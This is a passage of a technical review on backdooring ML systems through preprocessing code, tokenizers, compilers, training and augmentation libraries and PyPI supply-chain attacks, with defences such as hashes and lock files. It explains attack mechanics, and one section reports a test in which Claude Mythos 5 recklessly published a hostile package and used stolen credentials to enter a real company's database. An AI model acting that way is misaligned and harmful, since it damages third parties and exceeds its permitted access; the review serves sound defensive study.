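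Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues (2026), in *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis*, recommend keeping negations when deleting stop words, though their experiments on tweets only compared deleting stop words with keeping them all. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, doubts that the step is worth having. In twelve tests on US Supreme Court opinions, using any of three widely used lists always lowered a classifier's score compared with deleting nothing, although the tests overlap and so are not independent. Deleting "and" and "or" also erases the legal distinction between the Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause and its Privileges or Immunities Clause. If a team finds no benefit in a stop-word list, removing the step also removes a file that somebody could tamper with.

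An altered normalizer can make different words identical by merging characters. In Greek, νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county", but a normalizer that strips accents turns both into νομος. Suppose a program has learned to send Greek documents containing "law" to the legal department, and an altered normalizer starts to strip accents. The program may then send county notices to the legal department too or, if νομος is not in its vocabulary, stop recognizing either word.

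The example of the two Greek words comes from *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024), in which Gorman and Pinter object to routine accent stripping. Hugging Face's tokenizer library offers it as a standard option, and the developers of GreekBERT, a language model for Greek, trained it on text without accents. Merging characters can also be a defence. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that converts Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters and removes invisible spaces, both in training and in use, because people insert such characters to fool detectors. An attacker who deleted one of those conversions would make the detector vulnerable again to that character alone.

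Normalization rules are often easy to replace. *SentencePiece* (2018) introduced a popular tokenizer that normalizes text using a table of string replacements, and users can supply their own table as a plain file. A defender may have trouble determining what the table should contain. Gorman and Pinter observe that even for well-documented models, it is often hard to find out how the developers prepared the training text.

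**A language detector that misroutes text.** Some systems detect a message's language and then pass the message to a classifier for that language. For example, the three-word spam filter from the previous section could have a Finnish counterpart with the same bias and a Finnish vocabulary. If a compromised detector labels the message with "free" and "winner" as Finnish, the message goes to a filter whose vocabulary contains none of its words. The score drops from 2.5 to the bias alone, −1.0, which gives a spam probability of 0.27. The message then goes to the inbox, even though both filters work correctly.

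Language detectors fail often enough that the effects of such an attack could pass for ordinary errors. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examined a moderation system for TikTok videos in Vietnamese and English. The system's detector gave no confident language label to 74 of 790 test videos (9.4%). The label was normally discarded after use, so the researchers had to change the system to keep a record. Errors can also be more common for particular groups. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) tested four ready-made language detectors on social media posts. At nearly every message length, they recognized posts in African-American English as English less often than posts in the English typical of white users. If an attacker targeted posts in African-American English, an operator might blame the extra errors on this known weakness.

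### Why not edit the weights?

Someone who can replace a model's tokenizer can often replace its weights too, since the files are stored in the same folder. This raises the question of why an attacker would alter the tokenizer instead of the weights.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ruled out direct edits to the weights because searching through so many parameters would be impractical for their attacker. That reason has become weaker. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), the attacker has a commercially available AI agent edit the weights of a model that takes images as input, so that a secret visual pattern triggers the backdoor.

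A tokenizer edit is still much smaller and easier to understand. It changes one or two lines of a text file, while the largest open model in Wang and colleagues' tests has 70 billion parameters. The attacker can also predict the edit's effect, at least on the token IDs.

Readable files should also help defenders, but only to a point. A program that checks for two strings with the same ID would catch NVIDIA's example but miss a swap like the ones in Huang and colleagues' attack, because each ID still belongs to exactly one string. Reading the file by eye is also unreliable. *TokSuite* (2025) notes that a vocabulary built without Unicode normalization can contain two entries for "é" that look identical but have different bytes. Fogel and colleagues needed to add fewer than ten lines to chat templates, which may be hundreds of lines long.

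Reuse makes the tokenizer even more attractive to attackers. Developers frequently retrain a model for a new task but keep its tokenizer, and NVIDIA estimates that one tokenizer may serve hundreds of derived models. As Divyanshu warns, an altered vocabulary file survives this retraining, but an input-side attack may lose some of its effect. If a developer retrains with "good" already carrying the ID of a negative word, that ID will appear in many favourable reviews, and the model will probably learn to treat it as praise. A rare trigger is more likely to keep working because it hardly appears in the new training data.

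*Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) reports that existing scanners look for malicious weights, embedded programs and files that run code when loaded. An altered tokenizer.json contains none of these and has the same structure as a genuine one. The paper also reports that no scanner for this kind of attack was publicly available in May 2026. Hugging Face's own checks also missed the altered templates of Wang and colleagues. When they then asked GPT-4o to judge whether templates were malicious, it flagged none of those written for the spam, film-review or 14-class datasets.

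The file format affects how much a hash check covers. A GGUF file holds the weights, vocabulary and chat template together, so a hash of the whole file changes if any of them does. With SafeTensors, the tokenizer is usually in a separate file, so an operator who hashes only the weights won't detect a changed tokenizer.

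## What have experiments outside text processing shown?

Image classifiers don't use a vocabulary file, but an attacker can tamper with other small preprocessing settings, such as a picture's size and orientation. In *Beyond the Model*, the most direct test so far of tampering with preprocessing, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed those settings inside real Android apps without altering the models.

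### Sideways pictures in Android apps

Sang and colleagues collected 1,046 apps from Google Play and identified 517 that ran a model on the phone itself. Of these, 320 used ML Kit, a Google library, and about nine in ten of those used it to detect faces. Before a picture reaches the model, ML Kit records its height, its width and the angle needed to turn it upright. The researchers took the apps apart, changed the code that records these three numbers and put the apps back together, all without needing to know anything about the models.

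Many developers obfuscate their apps by replacing the names in the code with meaningless ones, to deter this kind of editing. Obfuscation gave little protection here because it doesn't change fixed numbers or calls to Android's own functions, and these were enough to find the right place in the code automatically. The apps also contained copies of the same library, so a few search rules worked for most of them.

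The researchers managed to inject code into 261 of the 320 ML Kit apps (81.56%), or 50% of all 517 apps with a model on the phone. This doesn't mean that all 261 apps then gave wrong answers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks on phones and other small devices by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes all 261 as compromised, which makes it easy to confuse successful injection with wrong answers.

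When Sang and colleagues changed the rotation value in two apps, face detection stopped working, and so did selfie segmentation, which separates a person from the background. They also report that most apps in a random selection malfunctioned, but they do not give the size of the selection. Larger height and width values slowed face detection in Google's sample code.

Neither of these functions classifies images, but there is no reason to think a classifier would be less affected. ML-EXray, the study of accidental preprocessing errors, found that rotated images also reduce image classifiers' accuracy.

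The attack disrupts every picture and does not steer the model towards any particular answer. Rotating only the pictures that contain a trigger would take little extra code, but the researchers did not test this variant.

The study also assumes that the attacker downloads an app, alters it and uploads the copy to an unofficial app market, where few people check whether it matches the original. A malicious update to ML Kit itself could reach many apps at once, including those on Google Play, but the attacker would first have to get the code into Google's own release. The experiment didn't involve tampering with ML Kit at its source, so it doesn't show how hard that would be.

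### A backdoor added by the compiler

The ImpNet experiment by Clifford and colleagues has the two things missing from the Android study, a trigger and an answer of the attacker's choosing. They altered TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models. When the altered compiler translates a model, it adds a small detector that examines the model's input. The detector produces a number t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The compiled program then returns, in effect,

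(1 − t) · f(z) + t · y\*,

where z = φ(x) is the list of features that reaches the model and y\* is the attacker's chosen output. If t is 0, the result is exactly f(z). The weights inside f stay clean because the detector is a separate calculation that runs beside them. The attacker needs no access to the training data.

The trigger is a particular pattern of repetition. An attacker can hide it in an ordinary-looking sentence, or in changes too slight to see in a small patch of an image. In one example, the classifier labels a picture of a cat "lion". In another, a filter for harmful content lets a violent text through.

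Text usually goes through the tokenizer before it reaches the compiled model, so Clifford and colleagues had to design a pattern that would still be recognizable in the token IDs. A compromised preprocessing library would not need a pattern that survives tokenization.

ImpNet's attack succeeded 100% of the time on both images and text, and it did not reduce clean accuracy. For comparison, Clifford and colleagues list a well-known attack that poisons training images, which succeeded 92.7% of the time on average and reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 points. They warn that the studies used different models and datasets.

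A fixed rule with a very rare trigger can be expected to get perfect scores. The experiment's contribution is showing that such a rule can be added to a real compiler with a negligible effect on speed.

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways it could reach a victim:

- The victim downloads a model that somebody else has already compiled.
- The victim installs a ready-built compiler without checking it.
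- The attacker contributes code to a genuine compiler, for example to support a new type of chip.

The last of these most resembles an attack on a preprocessing library, because the malicious code comes inside software that the victim has good reason to trust.

### Why the stage of insertion matters

Before compilation, an auditor has nothing to find because the training data, model design and weights are all clean. After compilation, the backdoor is in the machine code. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled BERT model with a reverse-engineering tool and found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. The program's top-level structure had not changed. They consider finding such code intractable in general, but possible for someone who already knows exactly what the attack looks like.

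The only remaining place to look is the compiler itself. Someone who read its source code line by line could notice a detector that a compiler has no reason to contain. The researchers therefore conclude that defenders can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserts them.

The conclusion is an unproven judgement based on this attack and a survey of known defences. It probably applies more to some preprocessing libraries than others. Much preprocessing code is Python, which a defender can read on the machine that runs it. But the fastest image and tokenizer libraries contain compiled parts, and a defender who has only the compiled parts faces the same difficulty as with ImpNet.

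An unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor that an attacker has hidden in a model's weights. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) found that official compilers usually preserve a model's decisions but slightly change its calculations. An attacker can exploit these changes by designing a model that behaves normally before compilation, even when the trigger is present, but has a working backdoor afterwards. Testing the model before compilation would therefore not reveal the backdoor. On clean inputs, the models gave the same answers before and after compilation 100% of the time.

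### Hostile code that runs during training

An attacker can also compromise code that developers use only for training. During training, a program repeatedly computes a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the code that computes the loss. For each batch of training examples, the altered code makes extra copies that contain a trigger and gives them the attacker's label. It then computes a combined loss,

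ℓ = α₀ · ℓ(normal examples) + α₁ · ℓ(triggered examples),

so the model learns its proper task and the backdoor together. The attacker never sees the training data or the finished model and therefore cannot tune the two coefficients α₀ and α₁ in advance. The altered code works them out during training.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the backdoor made the model label 99% of pictures containing the trigger as "hen". The trigger could be a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel or a toy in the scene. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 0.4 points.

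Another model learned to rate film reviews as positive if they mentioned the director Ed Wood, whether or not the attacker wrote them. It rated 98% of reviews that mentioned him as positive, compared with 53% for the model without the backdoor, while its overall accuracy stayed at about 91%.

The backdoor can also give the model a different task. A model that counted the faces in a photograph learned to identify four particular people when one pixel was switched off. It identified them correctly 62% of the time and remained almost as good at counting faces.

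Existing tests would probably have missed the altered code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular codebases for training models checked only the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number, not whether its value was correct.

### Backdoors in data augmentation

Data augmentation is closer to preprocessing. Developers often train on randomly altered copies of their images, such as rotated or blurred ones, so that the model learns to ignore such differences. They commonly get the code for this from outside libraries. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three malicious versions of this code, none of which requires changing the stored dataset.

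The simplest version of the attack applies an ordinary transformation, such as a 45-degree rotation, to some of the training images and changes their labels to one the attacker chose. The model learns to treat the rotation as a trigger. Across three standard image datasets, the model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.97% of rotated test images, and its accuracy on clean images changed by less than one percentage point. A vertical flip was less effective. On the hardest dataset, it worked 92% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by about three points.

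A developer could discover this attack by checking the labels after augmentation. The other two versions don't change the labels. One uses a neural network to generate new training images and hides the backdoor in that network's weights, where nobody can find it by reading the code. This version is much less practical because it reduced clean accuracy by 16 to 58 points.

The remaining version uses AugMix, a real augmentation method that blends several random transformations of an image. The hostile code chooses the supposedly random settings so that a batch of correctly labelled images pushes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as a backdoored batch would. After normal training, ten such batches made the trigger work up to 95.8% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points in that test, which a careful developer might notice. The code that searches for the settings would also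 look suspicious, even though every image and label would look legitimate.

The hostile extensions that Rahaman and colleagues studied can also make a weak attack on training much stronger. When their extension detects an invisible mark in a training image, it magnifies that image's effect and replays the image in later batches. With this extension, a single poisoned image gave the attack a success rate above 97% on three image datasets. Ordinary poisoning with so few images has almost no effect.

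There is less evidence for sound. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a model to recognize vehicles from street recordings. When 48 trucks (0.5% of the data) were relabelled as cars, the model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

This result deserves little weight. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that always answered "car" would be nearly as accurate. The original model probably did not recognize trucks well, since missing almost all of them should otherwise have lowered accuracy by more than two points. Dahme lists the code that turns recordings into spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time, as another place to attack, but did not test this.

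### Where the backdoor ends up

Training-time and inference-time attacks differ most clearly in what remains after the operator removes the hostile library. If the library tampered with training, the backdoor is already in the weights and in every copy of them, so the developer has to retrain or repair the model. If the library tampered only with inference, replacing it with a clean copy restores correct answers from the next input onwards.

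Inference-time tampering is easier to repair but harder to investigate. It leaves no trace in the model, so an operator who wants to know which past decisions were wrong needs the original inputs and a record of the software that processed them.

Training-time attacks leave traces in the weights, but a hash check won't find them because the developer computes the hash after training, when the backdoor is already there. Finding the traces requires analysing the model itself, and several published tools search models for signs of a trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that hostile training code can also train the model to evade such tools. ImpNet leaves no traces in the weights, so tools that examine them can't detect it.

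Hostile training code has to run only once, though it adds work to training, while hostile inference code has to stay on the victim's system for as long as the attacker wants the attack to work.

Developers often use the same library to resize images for training and for live use. If that library rotated every picture in both stages, it might do little damage, like a stop-word list that drops "not" in both, but a trigger that is absent from the training data would still work.

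### How much evidence there is

Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 on models that run on phones and other small devices. Only two of the 17 attack papers they found concerned the integrity of the model's results. One was the study by Sang and colleagues. The other, DeepPayload (2021), inserted a trigger detector into the model file itself. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps and recognized the trigger 93.5% of the time. A hash check of the model file would expose the change.

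Research on defences has a similar gap. Of the 44 defence papers in the review, 27 are about protecting intellectual property, mainly by preventing model theft, and three address integrity. The review's search terms were specific to small devices, so these counts do not cover work on servers, and ImpNet is not among the attacks it covers.

Newer work has not filled the gap. *Targeted Manipulation* doubled the slope of a model's forecast by changing stock prices by at most about 2%, but it did not measure an attack that makes such changes from inside a library. Rahaman and colleagues describe an inference-time version of their extension that checks for a trigger and, if it finds one, raises the score of the attacker's class. This version changes the output but leaves the features and weights correct.

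None of these experiments measures how well a compromised image or audio library can use a trigger to force a chosen label at inference time. The closest evidence comes from altered tokenizers and chat templates. The attack would probably still work on images, because replacing an input's features with those of another input works against any deterministic classifier. It is less certain that an attacker could get the code into a library that people use and keep it there unnoticed.

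| Study | Place of tampering | Do the weights change? | Targeted or disruptive | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues | Image preprocessing in Android apps | No | Disruptive | Code injected into 261 of 320 apps; loss of function shown on two |
| Clifford and colleagues | Compiler | No | Targeted | 100% success; no loss of clean accuracy |
| DeepPayload, as described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues | Model file in Android apps | The model file changes | Targeted | Worked on 54 of 116 apps; recognized 93.5% of triggers |
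| *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* | Model designed to change when an honest compiler translates it | Yes | Targeted | Same answers on all clean inputs before and after compilation |
| *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* | Loss computation during training | Yes | Targeted | 99% success on ImageNet; accuracy down by at most 0.4 points |
| Rance and colleagues, rotation | Augmentation library | Yes | Targeted | At least 99.97% success; accuracy changed by less than one point |
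| Rance and colleagues, AugMix | Augmentation library | Yes | Targeted | Up to 95.8% success; accuracy down by 4.7 points |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Software that runs the training calculations | Yes | Targeted | Over 97% success from one poisoned image |
| Dahme | Training labels | Yes | Targeted | 95.7% of trucks labelled as cars; overall accuracy unchanged |

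## How does hostile code get into a library that a pipeline depends on?

Most Python developers install libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository where anyone can open an account and publish a package under an unused name. The usual installer, pip, also downloads every package that the chosen ones depend on, directly or indirectly, so a developer who chooses three packages may receive dozens.

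### How many packages one text classifier trusts

A classifier might use spaCy to clean and split text, Hugging Face's transformers library to run the model, and PyTorch to do the calculations. The package metadata in Explosion's *spacy 3.8.20* (2026) lists 20 packages that spaCy depends on directly. Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) lists nine for transformers, including four that spaCy also depends on. One of the nine is huggingface-hub, which downloads models and depends on nine packages itself, according to DepScope's package-tracking page *huggingface_hub*.

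| Packages | New | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy, transformers and PyTorch | 3 | 3 |
| Needed by spaCy | 20 | 23 |
| Needed by transformers but not by spaCy | 5 | 28 |
| Needed by huggingface-hub and not yet counted | 5 | 33 |

The true total is higher, because this count leaves out PyTorch's own dependencies and includes the direct dependencies of only one other package. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) cites a study of ten package ecosystems in which one declared dependency brought in a median of 8 to 10 more.

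*Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) gives a larger figure for transformers: 305 direct and transitive dependencies, compared with 14 for requests, a popular library for fetching web pages. That count probably includes packages that only the library's developers or users of optional features need. PyPI Stats' *transformers* page lists nine required dependencies and more than 70 optional ones.

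One PyPI account publishes spaCy and at least five of its 20 dependencies, so a thief who stole it could alter at least six packages in this stack. Other packages have several accounts each. Ding and Stevens found 128 distinct accounts for 88 transitive packages, or about 1.5 per package. At that rate, the 33 packages above would have about 48 accounts, though the shared spaCy account suggests somewhat fewer.

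### Why a progress bar can alter a tokenizer

Many of these packages have nothing to do with text. For example, both spaCy and transformers need tqdm, which draws progress bars. A compromised tqdm could still interfere with text processing, because a Python program and the libraries it imports normally share one process and one area of memory, with no barriers between them. Gao and colleagues point out that any imported package, including a transitive dependency, can therefore replace the functions and variables of any other.

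An attacker who had compromised tqdm could use this against the toy spam filter:

1. The filter imports a library that imports tqdm, which runs tqdm's initialization file.
2. Hostile code in that file loads the tokenizer library and replaces its splitting function with one that looks for a trigger.
3. The filter then imports the tokenizer library itself. Python keeps one loaded copy of each library, so the filter gets the copy that the hostile code has already changed.

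From then on, every message passes through φ̃. The tokenizer library's files on disk are still genuine, and their hashes still match the published ones.

Gao and colleagues made one package change PyTorch's value of π to 3.0, regardless of import order. They also showed that a compromised function can alter variables inside the function that called it, even variables that were not passed to it. An attacker could put the code for either attack in a compiled component and withhold the source.

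Hostile code in a package can run even if the application never imports that package. Python lets an installed package add code that runs whenever Python starts, before the application's own code, and testing tools have legitimate uses for this. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that their code ran every time Python started. A spam filter that shared a Python installation with agent-framework would have run the malicious code too, even if the filter never imported the library.

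PyPI offered the two versions for about 45 minutes. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, or about 200 in an average 45 minutes. Aikido, a security company, considers automated build systems the most exposed, because they often install packages from scratch and hold valuable passwords.

### Stolen accounts and build systems

On 12 May 2026, a malicious version of the mistralai package, 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI and stayed available for about three hours. Programs use this package to send text to Mistral's language models, so it would be part of the preprocessing in any system that asks one of those models for a label. Mistral (2026) had not released this version. After investigating, the company blamed a worm (a self-spreading program) that had arrived through a compromised third-party package called TanStack and affected a developer's device.

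The malicious code ran when a program on Linux imported the package. It downloaded a second file and ran it in the background under a name that borrowed from the transformers library. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the malware also tried to spread to every package it could reach. Developers' machines often hold the credentials for publishing their packages, so one infected machine can lead to malicious releases of many unrelated projects.

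Sources disagree about exactly how the hostile code got in. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the project's code repository contained no commit, tag or release run for version 2.4.6, and that the upload bypassed the normal release process. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) calls the incident an account takeover. But the security company Root writes that the release came through the project's official publishing path. GitLab's explanation is more credible because it repeats an advisory from the project itself.

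An attacker who controls the machines that build a package can publish malicious code through its normal release process. In October 2026, the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' language models, built, signed and published a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

### Names that lead to the wrong package

Some attackers leave the real package alone and publish another one that people will install by mistake. The developers of PyTorch release a test version every night, and in 2022 that version needed a package called torchtriton. They hosted torchtriton on their own package index but had not registered the name on PyPI. That December, somebody else registered the name there and uploaded a hostile package. When pip found the same name in both places, it installed the PyPI version.

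Anyone who used pip to install the nightly version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the wrong package. PyTorch learned of it on 30 December. The stable version was not affected, and the hostile program ran only if code imported triton, which PyTorch does not do by default. The developers then switched to a new package name and registered a harmless placeholder for it on PyPI, so that nobody could repeat the attack. This kind of attack is often called dependency confusion.

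A simpler method is to register a package name that looks like a popular one and wait for developers to mistype the popular name. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of Python dependencies, calls these lookalikes a primary risk because developers can import them by accident. Attackers can also register package names that AI coding tools make up, before anyone tries to install them. Ding and Stevens cite research showing that language models often invent such names when they write code.

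### A package published by an AI model

In 2026 an AI model carried out an attack of this kind by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

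Claude found setup instructions for new developers in the fictional company's files that named a PyPI package that did not exist. It decided to publish a hostile package under that name so that the company's computers would install it. Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to pay for a phone number and failed, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

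The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. By then 15 real computers had run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The hostile code copied the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get into the company's database.

Anthropic first judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model's written reasoning treated the internet as a simulation. Anthropic revised that judgement in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that Claude had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test,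 Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Claude opened the account, wrote the package and published it without human help. A person would take the same steps to distribute a hostile preprocessing library, although Claude was trying to find a hidden text, not to alter anyone's features.

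### Hostile insiders

These routes all involve an outsider, but a maintainer who turns hostile already has permission to publish, and a contributor only needs to persuade a maintainer to accept a change. Gao and colleagues mention an incident caused by an insider at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It is the closest documented case in machine learning, though it happened inside a company and did not involve the maintainer of a public library.

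Hostile contributions may be hard to stop because reviewers are not looking for them. Gao and colleagues used a language model to analyse security discussions in the 50 most popular machine-learning projects on GitHub. Such discussions were sparse, and about as common as in popular projects outside machine learning. The basic frameworks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, lagged behind the applications built on them. A small change to the way a library scales numbers would also not open files or contact other computers, so a reviewer would need some knowledge of machine learning to see the harm in it.

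### Model files that run code

Hostile code can also arrive in a file that looks like data. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions that Python runs when it loads the file. Developers have long used pickle to share models, and many also use it to save preprocessing objects, such as a word counter with its vocabulary.

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) shows that hostile instructions in a pickle file can change a model in memory as the file loads. They can alter the weights or replace the functions that handle the model's inputs and outputs. Comparing stored copies of the model does not reveal these changes, because they exist only while the program runs.

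In one demonstration, the security company altered the weights of the language model GPT-2-XL so that it recommended drinking bleach to treat flu. The added code made the file less than 0.1% larger and checked the computer's time zone before acting, so an attacker could limit the attack to one region. In another demonstration, the replaced function recorded users' private data and printed it all when a document contained a secret word.

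Trail of Bits did not test a classifier, but its function, which intercepts the model's input and looks for a secret word, would act as the triggered extractor φ̃ if it replaced the features instead of recording the text. The hostile code can be in any pickle file that the program loads, such as a saved word counter, not just the one that contains the model.

These were demonstrations, not real incidents. Trail of Bits recommends safer formats such as SafeTensors, which keep hostile code from getting in this way, and warns that determined attackers can get past pickle scanners.

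### What the hostile code did

The five malicious packages above all stole information:

| Package | Date | What its code did |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | December 2022 | Sent out system details, environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder |
| mistralai 2.4.6 | May 2026 | Collected credentials from the places where developers usually keep them |
| Claude Mythos 5's package | Disclosed July 2026 | Copied a security company's credentials |
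| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | Stole credentials and loaded tools for running further code |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | November 2026 | Looked for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated build systems |

The person behind torchtriton later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company. Root also reports that the mistralai code had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file on Linux machines that appeared to be in Israel or Iran. Mistral's advisory mentions only the theft.

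### Has anyone altered features in a real attack?

None of these five incidents involved altered features or labels. Similarly, Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier real-world supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks had all targeted the underlying operating system.

This evidence is limited because five incidents are a tiny sample and Gao and colleagues could judge only the attacks that somebody had discovered. They cite one collection of 4,669 malicious Python package files. Searching such a collection for code that replaces another library's text or image functions would be a better test.

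One possible explanation is that attackers rarely bother. Stolen credentials are useful wherever they come from, and a thief can use them within minutes. Altered features are worth something only on a machine that runs a suitable classifier, and only to someone who gains from its mistakes. The hostile code must also stay in place, whereas PyPI removed most of these packages within hours. (Copies can last longer. Mistral told users to check their stored container images and package caches for the bad version.)

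An attacker doesn't need to know much about the target. To substitute the features of another input, the attacker needs only one message that the filter is known to accept. A library as common as transformers, with about 125 million downloads a month, would bring the code to a great many classifiers at once, and a spammer could profit from that without knowing who had installed it.

The other explanation is that such attacks happen and nobody notices. Credential thieves have to read private files and send them somewhere, and Gao and colleagues note that ordinary security tools watch for this. Code that changes a word count does neither. The known incidents are therefore biased toward attacks that were easy to detect.

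We can roughly estimate how many attacks could have happened without any being recorded. If defenders notice each attack independently with probability d, they miss all k attacks with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. If d is 5%, which is only a guess, the chance of an empty record is 36% with 20 attacks and about 5% with 60. Under that assumption, a few dozen attacks could plausibly have gone unnoticed, but not several hundred.

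The known attackers' behaviour supports the first explanation, at least for public packages. Whoever altered mistralai could have changed the text that the package passes to a language model, but investigators who examined the code found theft and, in Root's account, destruction. The attackers behind LiteLLM's October release had a similar opportunity and also took credentials. The difficulty of detecting altered features does not explain these findings, because the investigators examined the hostile code itself.

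Little of this reasoning applies to an attacker who wants to fool one organization's classifier. Scanners may examine a public release within the hour, so it would be safer to buy or steal the organization's credentials and change a private package or a tokenizer file on its servers. The thefts in the table supply the credentials for such an attack, which would not appear on any public list of malicious packages.

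## What do pinned versions and hashes prevent?

Python developers often list the packages a program needs in a text file named requirements.txt. Suppose the toy spam filter uses a made-up library, toytext, which in turn needs another made-up library, toydecode. The developer has tested version 2.1.4 of toytext and can ask for it in four ways:

| Level | Lines in the file |
|---|---|
| No version | `toytext` |
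| Version range | `toytext>=2.1,<3` |
| Exact version | `toytext==2.1.4` |
| Exact versions with hashes | `toytext==2.1.4 --hash=sha256:5d1e…` and `toydecode==1.0.2 --hash=sha256:a07c…` |

An attacker who can publish either library has several ways to get a hostile file onto a fresh machine:

| Attacker's move | No version | Range | Exact version | Exact versions with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
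| Release toytext 2.1.5 | Installed | Installed | Ignored | Ignored |
| Release a new toydecode | Installed | Installed | Installed | Ignored |
| Add a file to toytext 2.1.4 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Replace a file in toytext 2.1.4 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Blocked |

If a file gives no version for a package, or only a range, pip installs the newest release that fits. An attacker can choose a version number for the hostile release that falls within the range. Listing an exact version stops pip from installing a newer release of that package. But the third file doesn't list toydecode, which toytext depends on, so pip still installs the newest toydecode that toytext accepts.

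Even with an exact version pinned, pip may have several files to choose from. One release can contain a source archive and several wheels, which are ready-built files for particular systems and Python versions. Someone with a stolen account could add a malicious wheel for a newer Python version to an old, trusted release, and pip would install it on machines with that Python version. In July 2026, PyPI closed most of this gap with a rule described in *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, and it advises users not to rely on the new rule yet.

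Replacing a file on PyPI is harder. In *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, Stufft (2015) announced that PyPI would no longer accept a previously used file name, even if the original file was gone. A company's private package index may have no such rule, and an attacker who controlled an index's server could ignore the rule.

### Hash checking and lock files

In hash-checking mode, pip computes the hash of each file it downloads and compares it with the one in the requirements file. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a single hash in that file turns the mode on for all packages, including transitive dependencies, and each then needs an exact version and a hash. If the developer forgot to list toydecode, pip would stop the installation with an error.

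The hash has to come from the developer's own file. PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, which helps pip detect damaged downloads, but an attacker who could change the package on the server could probably change that hash too.

With the `--no-require-hashes` option, added in version 26.2, pip checks hashes only where the requirements file provides them, so one unhashed package can again let hostile code in. pip's documentation also recommends refusing source archives, because installing from one can run code from the package.

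A lock file is a generated list of every package a program needs, with exact versions and hashes, so nobody has to write the hashes by hand. When the developer Simon Willison used pip to lock two packages, it produced a 519-line file. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* defines the format that has been Python's standard since April 2025. The installer first checks that the lock file supports the machine's Python version, then selects the packages, downloads the listed files and checks each one's size and hash.

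A common shortcut, the command `pip freeze`, records versions without hashes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that its output is not a lock file.

Pinning only the packages that a developer chose achieves little. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated this for 20,000 JavaScript projects over a year. On average, the number of dependency links that would accept a new release automatically fell by 1%, from 432 to 428. In projects with more than about 500 dependencies, pinning increased this number, because JavaScript's npm installer can install several versions of the same package side by side. The average number of dependencies with known security flaws rose from 2.1 to 2.7, assuming that nobody updated the pins.

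Python's installer allows only one version of each package, so pinning shouldn't backfire like this. The main problem remains, because pinning only the three packages chosen for the text classifier in the previous section would leave the other 30 free to change. He and colleagues recommend that application developers pin the whole set with a lock file, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did.

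### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers published two other hostile versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, seven months before the one described above. The attack probably began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. A group known as TeamPCP released a hostile version of Trivy on 19 March.

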